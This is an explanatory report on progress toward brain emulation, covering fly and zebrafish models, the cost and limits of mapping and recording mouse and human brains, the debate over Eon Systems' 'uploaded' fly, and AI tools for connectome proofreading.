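When v passes 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, v and g return to zero, and the neuron can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches its targets 1.8 milliseconds after the neuron fires. Each excitatory synapse then adds 0.275 millivolts to the target's g, and each inhibitory synapse subtracts the same amount. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to receive a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

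The wiring map gave the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Shiu and colleagues used a program's predictions of the transmitter each neuron releases to decide which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The only number they fitted was the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

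They then tested the model on feeding and antennal grooming, mostly by comparing its predictions with experiments in which researchers imaged, silenced or activated the same neurons in real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues count 91% of 164 predictions as correct. One of the predictions, that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, was new. A companion study used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

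This is a remarkable result for a model with one fitted number, because it was reasonable to expect a network of identical neurons to produce nonsense. But the tests were fairly easy in some ways. Feeding and grooming are reflexes with short, strong pathways from the senses to the muscles, and biologists already knew a lot about both. Most predictions were about whether a neuron would respond or affect the behavior, which is a much coarser question than when it would fire. How impressive 91% is also depends on how often a guess of "no effect" would have been right, since most of the brain has little to do with feeding.

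The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them. In the version Wang and colleagues ran, stimulating about 20 sugar-sensing neurons produced activity in only a few hundred of the 140,000 neurons, so the experiment didn't test the other 99%. Errors may go unnoticed too, because inhibiting a neuron that isn't firing has no visible effect. The model has no gap junctions, no learning, and no hunger or other internal states that would change how the fly responds to sugar.

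### Training a circuit to do its job

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) instead used training to fill in the missing numbers in their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. This part repeats nearly the same circuit in hundreds of columns. From detailed maps of a small region, they built a network of about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. They kept the wiring fixed, but didn't know the resting voltage or response speed of each type of neuron, or how strongly a synapse between any two types acts. They set these values by training the network to report the direction and speed of motion in clips from an animated film.

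The trained network reproduced properties that earlier experiments had found in real neurons, such as which cells respond to light getting brighter or darker and which respond most to movement in a certain direction. The training hadn't used recordings of any of those neurons. The results got much worse when the team changed the wiring or the signs of the synapses, so the connectome provided information that training couldn't replace.

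This method works only if researchers know what the circuit is for. Vision researchers had good reason to think these neurons detect motion, but nobody could write down a task like that for most of the fly's central brain. The method is a partial exception to the claim that emulators need to understand only the parts, because a little knowledge of the whole replaced thousands of measurements of the parts. It also produces a model of a generic fly. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, that can last for days, and training a model on a general task can't give it the habits of one particular fly.

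Perturbation experiments could replace the training task, and the wiring map would make them easier. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose activating fly neurons with light to measure how strongly each one affects the others. They point out that only about 0.01% of pairs of neurons are connected by synapses, so if unconnected neurons have no direct effect on each other, experimenters could skip nearly all the pairs. In the worm, however, Randi and colleagues found many effects that didn't match the synaptic wiring, and an experiment limited to connected pairs would miss them.

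### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. The video also showed an animation of brain activity beside the fly. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

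Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Shiu's brain model and a published simulation of the fly's body run in alternating 15-millisecond steps. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body. Some of these control turning, one controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. To turn these commands into leg movements, the team uses programs that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They describe the visual system's activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

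Shiu was on the team, and Futurism describes him as a senior scientist at Eon, so he has a financial interest in how people judge the model. He and four others wrote the 2025 report that gives the 91% figure.

Outside experts objected to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly, thousands of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's system simulates none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels, but by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before Eon gave it a body.

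Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body that can already walk can hide a brain model's mistakes, because it turns almost any signal into a normal-looking step. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants modellers to compare the activity inside the model with a real fly's. For example, one group of neurons works as the fly's compass, and an emulation should reproduce their pattern of activity as the fly turns.

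Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a realistic walk is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. They connected a model based on the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly. They concluded that the worm's wiring had served only as a source of varied activity, and that a randomly connected network would have worked as well.

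The experiment didn't include a random network, though one of the journal's reviewers asked for one. Another reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring may have contributed a useful rhythm, since worms crawl by bending rhythmically. The experiment also differs from Eon's system, which had hand-chosen connections and ready-made walking programs instead of the sphinx's trained network. Lifelike movement still isn't evidence for a brain model, because in both cases the ability to walk came from something other than the connectome.

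Researchers have since released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons across the brain and the previously missing nerve cord. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, programmers immediately made it run the video game Doom. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the subsequent demonstrations with published code didn't include a full loop from sensation to movement. One virtual fly seemed to play a rhythm game, but its creator had trained it on a single song, and it couldn't play any others.

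### Predicting a zebrafish's brain

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can observe activity in most of its brain with a microscope. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) used this to create ZAPBench, a public test of how well programs can predict brain activity. They recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, at roughly one image per second. The fish's head was fixed in place, but its tail could move, and the scene in front of the fish moved in response when it tried to swim. The recording covers nine conditions, including flashes of light, drifting stripes and patterns of moving dots. A program receives a stretch of this recording and has to predict roughly the next 30 seconds of activity in every neuron.

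Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the raw video rather than on the activity of separate neurons. It predicted better than programs that used the separate neurons when given only a short stretch of past activity, but the two did about equally well with a longer stretch. In a condition the network had never seen, it was better at predicting the next image than further ahead. Training it first on two other fish didn't help. Zanichelli and colleagues don't think this proves that data from one fish can't help with another, since it was one attempt on a new test.

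Even a program with a perfect score on ZAPBench wouldn't be an emulation. At one image per second, the recording is about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons, so a program could predict it without getting any individual spikes right. The programs also don't simulate the fish's senses or muscles. Voltage imaging can capture spikes in about a quarter to a third of the larva's brain, but so far such data exist for only one fish.

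ZAPBench matters more for the tests it will allow, because the same team has also imaged the wiring of the same fish. When the map is finished, modellers will be able to compare predictions made with the correct wiring, with scrambled wiring and with none. No test on the worm or the fly has done this for a whole brain with activity and wiring data from one animal. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) got encouraging results in a smaller study. They built a very simple model of the circuit that holds a fish's eyes in position, using about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from one larva. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other larvae.

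### How far the wiring goes

The worm and the fly seem to support opposite conclusions about how useful a wiring diagram is for prediction. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't predict how signals travel between many pairs of its neurons, but a crude model of the fly brain made correct predictions soon after researchers had a complete map.

Some of the difference probably comes from the animals themselves. Most worm neurons don't spike, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses. It also has so few neurons that each may have a special job, so an error in simulating one cell could ruin a behaviour. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that in larger brains neurons are more interchangeable and the wiring between them matters more. If that is right, simple neuron models might work better for a mouse than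 for a worm.

Another commenter replies that this holds only for independent errors. If a model gets thousands of synapses slightly wrong in different directions, the errors may cancel out. But if it leaves out a kind of signal, every neuron that uses the signal will be wrong in the same way, and adding neurons won't help. A tiny dose of LSD, for instance, can change the activity of an entire human brain. The fly makes dozens of neuropeptides, and the tests of Shiu's model weren't designed to show the effect of leaving them out.

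The two studies also tested different things. Randi and colleagues measured thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head, whether or not anyone knew what the neurons did. Shiu and colleagues tested two well-known reflexes with strong stimuli. A worm model might do quite well on a few reflexes chosen the same way, and the fly model might do badly if someone tested thousands of pairs at random. Until someone runs the same kind of test on both animals, the fly model's success is good evidence that a wiring diagram and crude model neurons can reproduce how some circuits behave, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

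### Difficulty or neglect

People who doubt that brain emulation is possible often argue that if biologists can't emulate the worm's 302 neurons after forty years, they are unlikely to emulate billions. Defenders usually reply that hardly anyone has seriously tried. OpenWorm depended on a loose community of contributors, and no organisation exists to collect all the data a worm emulation needs. Worm laboratories mostly receive grants for narrower questions, and their data come in different formats from different animals. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, said in 2021 that the field needed something like the Allen Institute, a large research organisation that brings many kinds of specialist together.

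The forty years are also a little misleading, because for about half of that time nobody had the tools to collect the most useful data, whatever their budget. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and recordings of large parts of the worm's brain came later.

Some of the missing work now looks manageable. If each of the 8,400 worms in the estimate above needed a 16-minute recording, one microscope could record them all in 2,240 hours, or a little over a year of eight-hour working days. Preparing the worms and identifying their neurons would take longer, but the project would still be much smaller than building a particle accelerator. Nobody has done it, which suggests that lack of interest explains part of the slow progress on the worm.

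Money would be less certain to solve the other problems. Nobody has a way to watch hundreds of neuropeptides spread through a living worm, and the voltage changes in many worm neurons are too small for present indicators to measure well. Even with a generous budget, researchers might spend ten years working on sensors before they could start the main experiments. Neglect also can't be the whole explanation, because the worm is one of the most thoroughly studied animals and has more wiring maps than any other.

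The computers are ready whatever the reason, so the overhang exists either way, but the reason affects how it might end. One determined sponsor could remove the main obstacle fairly quickly if it is money, but if nobody can yet measure the right things, more spending would help only after somebody invented the instruments. The worm also need not be the first animal emulated. Schons stresses that recording methods often don't transfer between species, and that a small, flexible animal can be harder to record than a larger one that keeps still.

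## What would have to be learned to emulate a mouse or a human?

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Their neurons are also harder to record. Researchers can realistically hope to record nearly every neuron in a worm or a young zebrafish and then map the wiring of the same animal. In a mouse, microscopes can reach only the neurons near the surface of the brain, and in a person, researchers can record hardly any individual neurons. An emulation project would therefore have to solve the structure-to-function problem for most of the cells, inferring how each one behaves from its anatomy.

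### Mapping the wiring

The largest synapse-level map of mouse brain tissue, made by the MICrONS consortium, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. This is about 0.2% of the brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, taken from the temporal lobe of a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published it in 2024, and their software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses.

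Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the human piece is about 0.00007% of a whole brain. A table in the same report gives 0.000001%, which must be a mistake, because a human brain is only about 1.2 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres.

Neither map is finished. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected about 1,700 axons (output fibres) in the mouse piece, and the first release of the human piece contained 104 corrected cells. This checking matters because small tracing errors add up along a fibre. A one-millimetre fibre crosses about 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. A tracing program that goes wrong once in every 100,000 slices on average would follow about 61% of one-millimetre fibres correctly from end to end, but fewer than 1% of one-centimetre fibres. A human brain is about 17 centimetres long, so a program accurate enough to map a fly's brain could be useless for mapping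 a person's.

Correction has also taken most of the money. A person needs about 40 hours to correct the local branches of one pyramidal neuron in the MICrONS data, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. Laboratories that hire a reconstruction service may pay $500 to $1,000. A zebrafish neuron, by comparison, costs about $100, including the imaging.

Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on what a complete mouse map would cost. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, costing $200 million to $300 million. Human correction would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report but say only that correction could cost more than $1 billion. The higher range fits the price of correcting each neuron better. Spread over 70 million neurons, $1 billion is about $14 each, while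 $7 billion to $21 billion is $100 to $300. Even $300 is less than a pyramidal neuron costs to correct, but about three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small and should be easier to trace.

Schons estimated in 2026 that mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million. His estimate relies on AI programs that do most of the correction, microscopes that are cheaper than electron microscopes, and protein barcodes. Researchers make the barcodes by using viruses to give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins. If damaged tissue interrupts a fibre, a program can match the pieces on either side by their markers.

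The estimate is best read as a target. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet map a whole brain with barcodes, partly because the best viruses for injection into the blood reached only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Barcodes would also be hard to use in people because the viruses have to infect the neurons while the brain is alive.

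The mapping projects under way are much smaller. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme of eleven projects. Two of them each aim to image about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2% to 3% of the whole brain. Cuts at the agency seem to have affected one of these two in early 2025, although the team was continuing without the agency's support.

### From a mouse to a human

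To trace the thinnest fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide, mappers want images that divide the tissue into cubes about 10 nanometres across. A human brain contains at least 1.2 × 10^21 such cubes. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, image 100 million to 200 million cubes per second. One microscope would need 190,000 to 380,000 years to image the whole brain. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 to 38,000 microscopes, which agrees with the estimate of 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues quote. Advanced microscopes of this general kind cost $500,000 to $10 million each, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion before maintenance.

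At two bytes per cube, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). By one estimate, all the digital storage in the world in 2025 comes to around 16 zettabytes. One compression method shrinks such images by up to 128 times without harming the later tracing, which would bring a human brain down to about 16 to 22 exabytes, enough to fill several large data centres. Early projects would probably want to keep more of the original images, though, because nobody knows which details will matter.

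The finished wiring map, with every connection in a human brain, would take 1.6 petabytes by the earlier estimate, about a millionth of the storage needed for the uncompressed images of the brain. Making a human emulation may therefore take far more storage than running one.

Other instruments can image a whole human brain much faster, but not in enough detail. SYNAPSE, a group of about ten X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific, has reached a cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years. The 300-nanometre resolution is good enough to locate cells and follow large bundles of fibres, but too coarse to trace individual connections.

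Schons multiplies his cost for a mouse by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human wiring map and tens of billions for each later one. He guesses that the first complete human emulation would cost tens of billions, which is less than his figure for the first wiring map alone, but he warns that the cost could easily be ten times higher. For comparison, Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, not counting medical research on the brain.

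### Why nobody expects to record a whole human brain

Mapping a brain is slow and expensive, but chemically fixed tissue stays preserved long enough for a scan to take ten years. Neural activity has to be recorded in a living brain, and physical limits constrain every known method.

Brain tissue scatters light, so the best microscopes for living tissue can see single cells only to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres, while a human brain is 93 millimetres high. These microscopes also scan point by point, so recording more neurons means spending less time on each or using more laser power, which heats and damages the tissue. In mice, the record is about a million neurons at two images per second. Recording every human neuron 200 times per second would produce 17 trillion measurements per second, more than eight million times as many. Researchers must also open the skull and genetically alter the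 neurons so that they glow when active.

Electrodes can record deep in the brain with excellent timing, but each one picks up only nearby cells. During operations on human patients, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons with a single probe for 10 to 20 minutes. At 100 neurons per probe, recording a whole human brain would take over 800 million probes, which would destroy the tissue.

Engineers have also proposed neural dust, wireless sensors 50 to 100 micrometres across that draw power from ultrasound. If every neuron had its own 50-micrometre cube, the sensors would take up about nine times the volume of the brain. Each sensor could record from several neurons, but there would still be little room. Ultrasound can also produce images without implanted sensors, though for now it mostly shows blood flow, at a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. Higher frequencies could in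 theory show single cells, but they don't travel as far through tissue.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain is permanently out of reach, and they expect the same problem in the mouse. "Permanently" is a little too strong, because the limits apply to known methods and a different kind of sensor might avoid some of them. Still, it is reasonable to plan without such a sensor. According to an Allen Institute article from May 2026, scientists may have to use the connections and molecules of some human neurons to predict what those neurons do.

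### Inferring behaviour from structure

Holler and colleagues (2021) tested whether anatomy can reveal the strength of each synapse, which a wiring map leaves out. They made electrical measurements in slices of mouse cortex and examined synapses with an electron microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength in this study. This helps mapping projects, because their images already show the size of each synapse. If the relationship holds throughout the brain, a project could estimate billions of strengths without further experiments. But the evidence comes from one part of the mouse cortex, and size doesn't show which receptors a synapse has or how quickly it weakens with repeated use.

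Expansion microscopy could fill in some of this. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart, which makes smaller details visible under an ordinary light microscope. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and traced its neurons about as accurately as other teams do with electron microscopes. In the same samples, fluorescent labels marked proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. Labels also showed gap junctions, which electron microscopes often fail to reveal.

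The team needed 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. But the microscope was a standard, relatively cheap model, so a project could buy many, and faster optics exist. Labelling enough different molecules is a harder problem. Researchers can label about 20 proteins in one sample, but Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds.

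Researchers would also have to learn what the labels mean. The usual proposal is to record from neurons, map and label the same neurons after death, and train a program to predict the recordings from the anatomy. The program could then estimate the behaviour of unrecorded neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to try this first in animals small enough to measure completely. The MICrONS data already allow a partial test in a mammal. The team recorded about 75,000 neurons for close to 20 hours and then mapped the tissue, but without detailed molecular labels.

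A rule that works in mice may not work in people. In macaque monkeys, cortical neurons receive two to five times fewer synapses than in mice, so a synapse of the same size may not have the same effect on the cell. Brain tissue removed by surgeons stays alive long enough for researchers to take electrical measurements from human neurons. Researchers could use these measurements to correct the rule, but only for the few regions where surgeons operate.

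How the brain learns may be the most difficult thing to infer. The anatomy records the result of past learning, so a map might contain a person's memories, but it doesn't show how the synapses would change next. To find that out, experimenters have to follow living synapses for hours or days, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can reliably track such changes in the structure of the brain. An emulation with the right synaptic strengths but the wrong learning rule might behave like the original at first and gradually lose its skills.

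### When different models fit the same recording

Suppose neuron B receives signals from neuron A and from a sensory cell S. Assume that its firing rate is a weighted sum of theirs:

B = w × A + u × S

A also receives signals from S, and whenever S fires 10 times per second, so does A. Researchers record B firing 10 times per second as well, and want to find w and u. Any two values that add up to 1 will fit:

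| Model | Normal activity | A silenced | A driven to 20 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, u = 0 | B fires at 10 | B fires at 0 | B fires at 20 |
| w = 0.5, u = 0.5 | B fires at 10 | B fires at 5 | B fires at 15 |
| w = 0, u = 1 | B fires at 10 | B fires at 10 | B fires at 10 |

Recording for another year wouldn't help choose between the models, because A and S always rise and fall together. But if an experimenter silences A, a single measurement of B is enough.

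Real neurons are noisier, so A would sometimes fire when S didn't, and a long recording would gradually favour one of the models. But a brain has many neurons that nearly always act together, and unrecorded cells may be driving them. Anatomy can also help distinguish the models. If the map shows no synapse from A to B, then w is probably 0, and if the synapses from A are three times as large in total as those from S, Holler's result suggests that w is about 0.75.

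Some ambiguities are harmless. In a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, doubling the resting voltage, the threshold, the reset voltage and every input doesn't change the spikes in any experiment that turns neurons on or off. The original and doubled models differ only in their units. The ambiguity between A and S matters because the emulation would go wrong as soon as something happened that the recording didn't cover, such as an injury to A.

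Billeh and colleagues (2020) built the Allen Institute's model of the mouse visual cortex by simulating about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones, and adjusting the connections until the firing resembled recordings from mice. Other experimenters confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring. But when Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) compared the model with the pattern of electrical current flowing in and out of cells at each depth of the cortex, the model didn't reproduce it. To fix this, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

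Nobody could perturb a whole mouse brain thoroughly with present methods. Stimulating 70 million neurons one at a time, for one second each, would take about 2.2 years, which is roughly how long a laboratory mouse lives. Experimenters could save time by stimulating many neurons at once in different combinations, but the light they use reaches only about as deep as their microscopes do. They can't use this method in people, for ethical reasons and because they have no safe way to deliver the light and the genes that make neurons respond to it. Almost every number in a human emulation would therefore have to come from anatomy and from rules researchers had learned from animals and brain slices.

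### How would anyone know that an emulation was faithful?

Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is that an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. A laboratory could test this by showing a mouse the same film twenty times, measuring how much its responses vary, and checking whether the emulation's responses fall within that range.

A program that always predicted the mouse's average response would pass this test easily, because its prediction would be closer, on average, to the response on any one showing than the response on another showing would be. A good emulation should vary from one run to the next about as much as the mouse does, and in the same ways.

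Predicting a brain's activity isn't enough to emulate it either. Wang and colleagues (2025), in a separate project from the fly model on Intel's chips, trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex. It predicted how the neurons would respond to new films without any data on their wiring. This is impressive and useful for studying vision, but like the networks trained on worm recordings, it isn't an emulation.

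Zador and colleagues (2023) propose an "embodied Turing test" of behaviour. An artificial animal passes if observers can't distinguish its behaviour in new surroundings from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Because the test compares only behaviour, a good imitation could pass without emulating the animal's brain.

The most informative tests would disturb the brain and the model in the same way. If silencing the same thousand neurons produces the same changes in both, and the modellers didn't use that experiment to build the model, the agreement is hard to explain as a lucky fit. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining activity, behaviour and perturbation tests because no single score is sufficient, but no standard set of tests exists yet.

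For a human, most of these comparisons are impossible, but testers could compare an emulation's conversation, habits and memories with those of the original person. If the emulation correctly answered a question about a childhood event that appeared nowhere in the data except the brain scan, that would be strong evidence that the scan had captured something important. A wrong answer would be much less useful because it wouldn't show whether the wiring, the connection strengths or the learning rule was at fault. Schons expects the earliest emulations to combine data from many individuals. Such an emulation would have no original to be compared with, so testers could check only whether it behaved like a typical mouse or person.

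### The Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to build a digital simulation of a rodent brain. Related goals later became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. Blue Brain had its own supercomputers, but nobody had mapped the wiring of mammalian cortex on a large scale, so the team had to generate the wiring with rules.

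They placed neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual piece of rat cortex at the densities that anatomists had measured. They divided each neuron into many compartments and adjusted its ion channels until it behaved like neurons in brain slices. The program formed possible synapses wherever the branches of two neurons came close, then removed enough to match the measured density. After nearly two decades of work, the recent version of the model has 4.2 million neurons, around 2% of a rat's total, and 14.2 billion synapses.

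The model did some things well. Its spontaneous activity was similar to that of a living animal, and it responded to simulated whisker movements with realistic timing. By suppressing selected neurons in the model, the team could reproduce results from experiments that used light to silence neurons in animals.

Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and critic of the project, objected in 2021 that such a model is realistic only in a statistical sense. A rat could have the model's connections, but nobody has found them in one. Zanichelli and colleagues add that neurons in real brains may connect according to more complicated rules than closeness, and that many different settings could have produced the same activity. The team also had to use measurements from mice, from adult rats (the model represents a young one) and from other parts of the cortex. Some of the tests used whisker signals, although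 the model represents a region that doesn't specialise in whiskers.

In the project's defense, it started before the necessary data existed, so it had to either infer the wiring or wait. Its methods for combining scattered measurements have informed later models of the mouse, and the team has released its software and part of the model. Schons says it produced useful tools and data, although several of the original goals proved harder than expected.

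Both sides are largely right, because they are judging different things. The project was a reasonable way to build tools and find out which measurements were missing, but it couldn't have produced an emulation, however fast its computers were, because its inputs never included the wiring of any particular rat. The Human Brain Project's budget is weaker evidence, since it covered more than this one model.

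### Is data really the bottleneck?

*Press & Media*, a page for journalists from MxSchons GmbH, which coordinated the 2025 report, gives the main finding as "Data is the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms". The company also encourages people to fund the field, so it has some interest in presenting the bottleneck as a problem that money can solve.

The table sorts what is missing into data (measurements people know how to make but haven't made), theory (rules nobody knows), and engineering (machines or methods that are too slow or expensive).

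| What an emulation needs | Where things stand | Mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| The wiring of a whole brain | about 0.2% of a mouse, 0.00007% of a human | engineering |
| The strength of each synapse | size predicts it in one part of mouse cortex | data from other regions and species |
| A firing rule for each neuron | good models of some cell types, from slices | data, and a theory that links molecules to behaviour |
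| A rule for learning | several rival models | theory |
| A list of details to leave out | unknown | theory |
| Tests of faithfulness | proposals, but no standard set | engineering, and recordings that may be impossible in humans |
| A computer to run it | enough for simple models, though slow at human size | engineering |

Even with unlimited computing power, neuroscientists couldn't run an emulated mouse today, because they don't have the data it would need. If they instead had the complete wiring of a mouse brain and correct numbers for a simple model of each neuron, Schons estimates that about 20 GPUs could run the emulation. A human model of the same kind would need around 20,000 GPUs and would run slowly. So the claim is right that a lack of computers to run a simple emulation isn't what is holding the field back.

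It is less convincing about algorithms, because working out function from structure takes a rule as well as data. More measurements would help to find the rule but may not be enough, as the worm's ten wiring maps suggest. A team that had the complete wiring of a human brain but no such rule would still have to guess most of the numbers in its emulation. The problem can be called one of data only if "data" includes the experiments that would lead to a theory, and nobody can say in advance how many experiments that would take.

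Hardware also matters more for measuring a brain than for running one. Mapping a human brain requires thousands of microscopes and at least exabytes of storage. Algorithms also affect how much the data costs. Most of the Wellcome cost estimate for mapping a mouse brain was wages for people correcting a program's mistakes. Schons's estimate is much lower, largely because he expects better programs to make fewer mistakes.

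## Could computing power itself supply the missing knowledge?

People who own spare computers have a reason to use them. If they could use them to produce the knowledge that emulation still lacks, the hardware overhang would shrink without anyone planning it. AI offers a precedent, since its developers got much of what they wanted by training large networks on a great deal of data, without finding out how brains work. Whether the same approach could work for emulation depends on how much of the missing knowledge people can get from computation and how much must come from living or preserved tissue.

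### Tracing neurons

Computing has helped most with tracing neurons. PATHFINDER, an AI system from 2025, finds fragments of neurons in microscope images, proposes ways to join them, and checks whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method when tracing axons in tissue from mouse cortex. Its developers calculate that people correcting the tracing of a whole mouse brain could work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

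If the full 84-fold gain applied to the whole job, the Wellcome report's estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for human correction would fall to between $83 million and $250 million. Imaging would still cost up to $300 million. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that promotes its own barcode method as an alternative, uses the same report to estimate that aligning and segmenting the images would cost $400 million a year for two years. The total would drop from between $8 billion and $22 billion to a little over $1 billion. Most of the remaining cost would be for image processing, which should keep getting cheaper, and microscopy, which more processors would not speed up.

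The 84-fold figure is a projection, since nobody has yet corrected a whole mouse brain. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, give a way to estimate the remaining work. They trained a program called MoGen on 1,795 mouse axons that people had already checked, and it learned to generate neuron shapes that experts couldn't tell from real ones. Adding these shapes to PATHFINDER's training data cut its errors by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years on a complete mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, about 3,400 person-years would remain. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) cites an estimate of 33 person-years for the first complete fly brain, so a mouse brain would still need about a hundred times as much checking. At the same rate, a human brain, which is roughly a thousand times larger than a mouse's, would need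 millions of person-years.

These programs also depend on human work because they learn from neurons that people have corrected. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) collects more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and a vision model trained on them matched human accuracy. That should reduce the labour further, but in *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) still call manual annotation the bottleneck in scaling up this kind of mapping.

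### General AI systems

A general AI system that could do neuroscience without special training would help with much more than tracing. Proofreading is a modest test of that ability because it involves small visual decisions with known answers. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed AI models electron microscope images with two pieces of tissue coloured red and blue, and asked whether the pieces belonged to the same neuron. The table gives the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing would score 50%.

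| Model | Mouse | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shown four examples | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, shown four examples | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after further training on expert decisions | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small network trained for the task | 94.9% | 90.1% |

The large commercial models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both did much worse than a small network trained on a few thousand labelled examples. Newer general models may do better. But proofreaders made about three million edits to the FlyWire map, and even a program with 95% accuracy would have got about 150,000 of them wrong, although it could pass doubtful cases to a person.

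One result favours the general models. Li and colleagues trained several models on mouse and fly tissue only, then tested them on human tissue. The best model with broad earlier training on images and text scored 77.3% at spotting places where the software had wrongly joined two neurons, compared with 66.9% for the best specialist network. General training may therefore reduce the number of new labels a project needs when it moves to another species, which would matter a great deal for human brains.

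This is still some way from doing neuroscience. An AI scientist would have to decide which experiments are worth running and interpret the results, and success at sorting images is poor evidence that it could do either. Even an excellent AI scientist would have to wait for experiments to run. For example, human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature before anyone can test how their synapses change with activity.

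### Fitting models to recordings

Suppose a brain model contains a million unknown numbers. A program could change one slightly, rerun the simulation and see whether the result moved closer to recorded brain activity, but it would need a million runs for each round of adjustments. Automatic differentiation, the method AI developers use to train neural networks, gets the same information by working backwards through a single run. This usually takes a few times as much computing as the run itself, plus memory to store the intermediate steps. The program then adjusts all million numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process.

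Simulators such as Jaxley, published in 2025, apply this to detailed neurons with many compartments. Modellers can now try to fit far more values at once than was practical when each one needed its own run. Here spare computing power replaces skilled work, because modellers used to set many of these values by hand.

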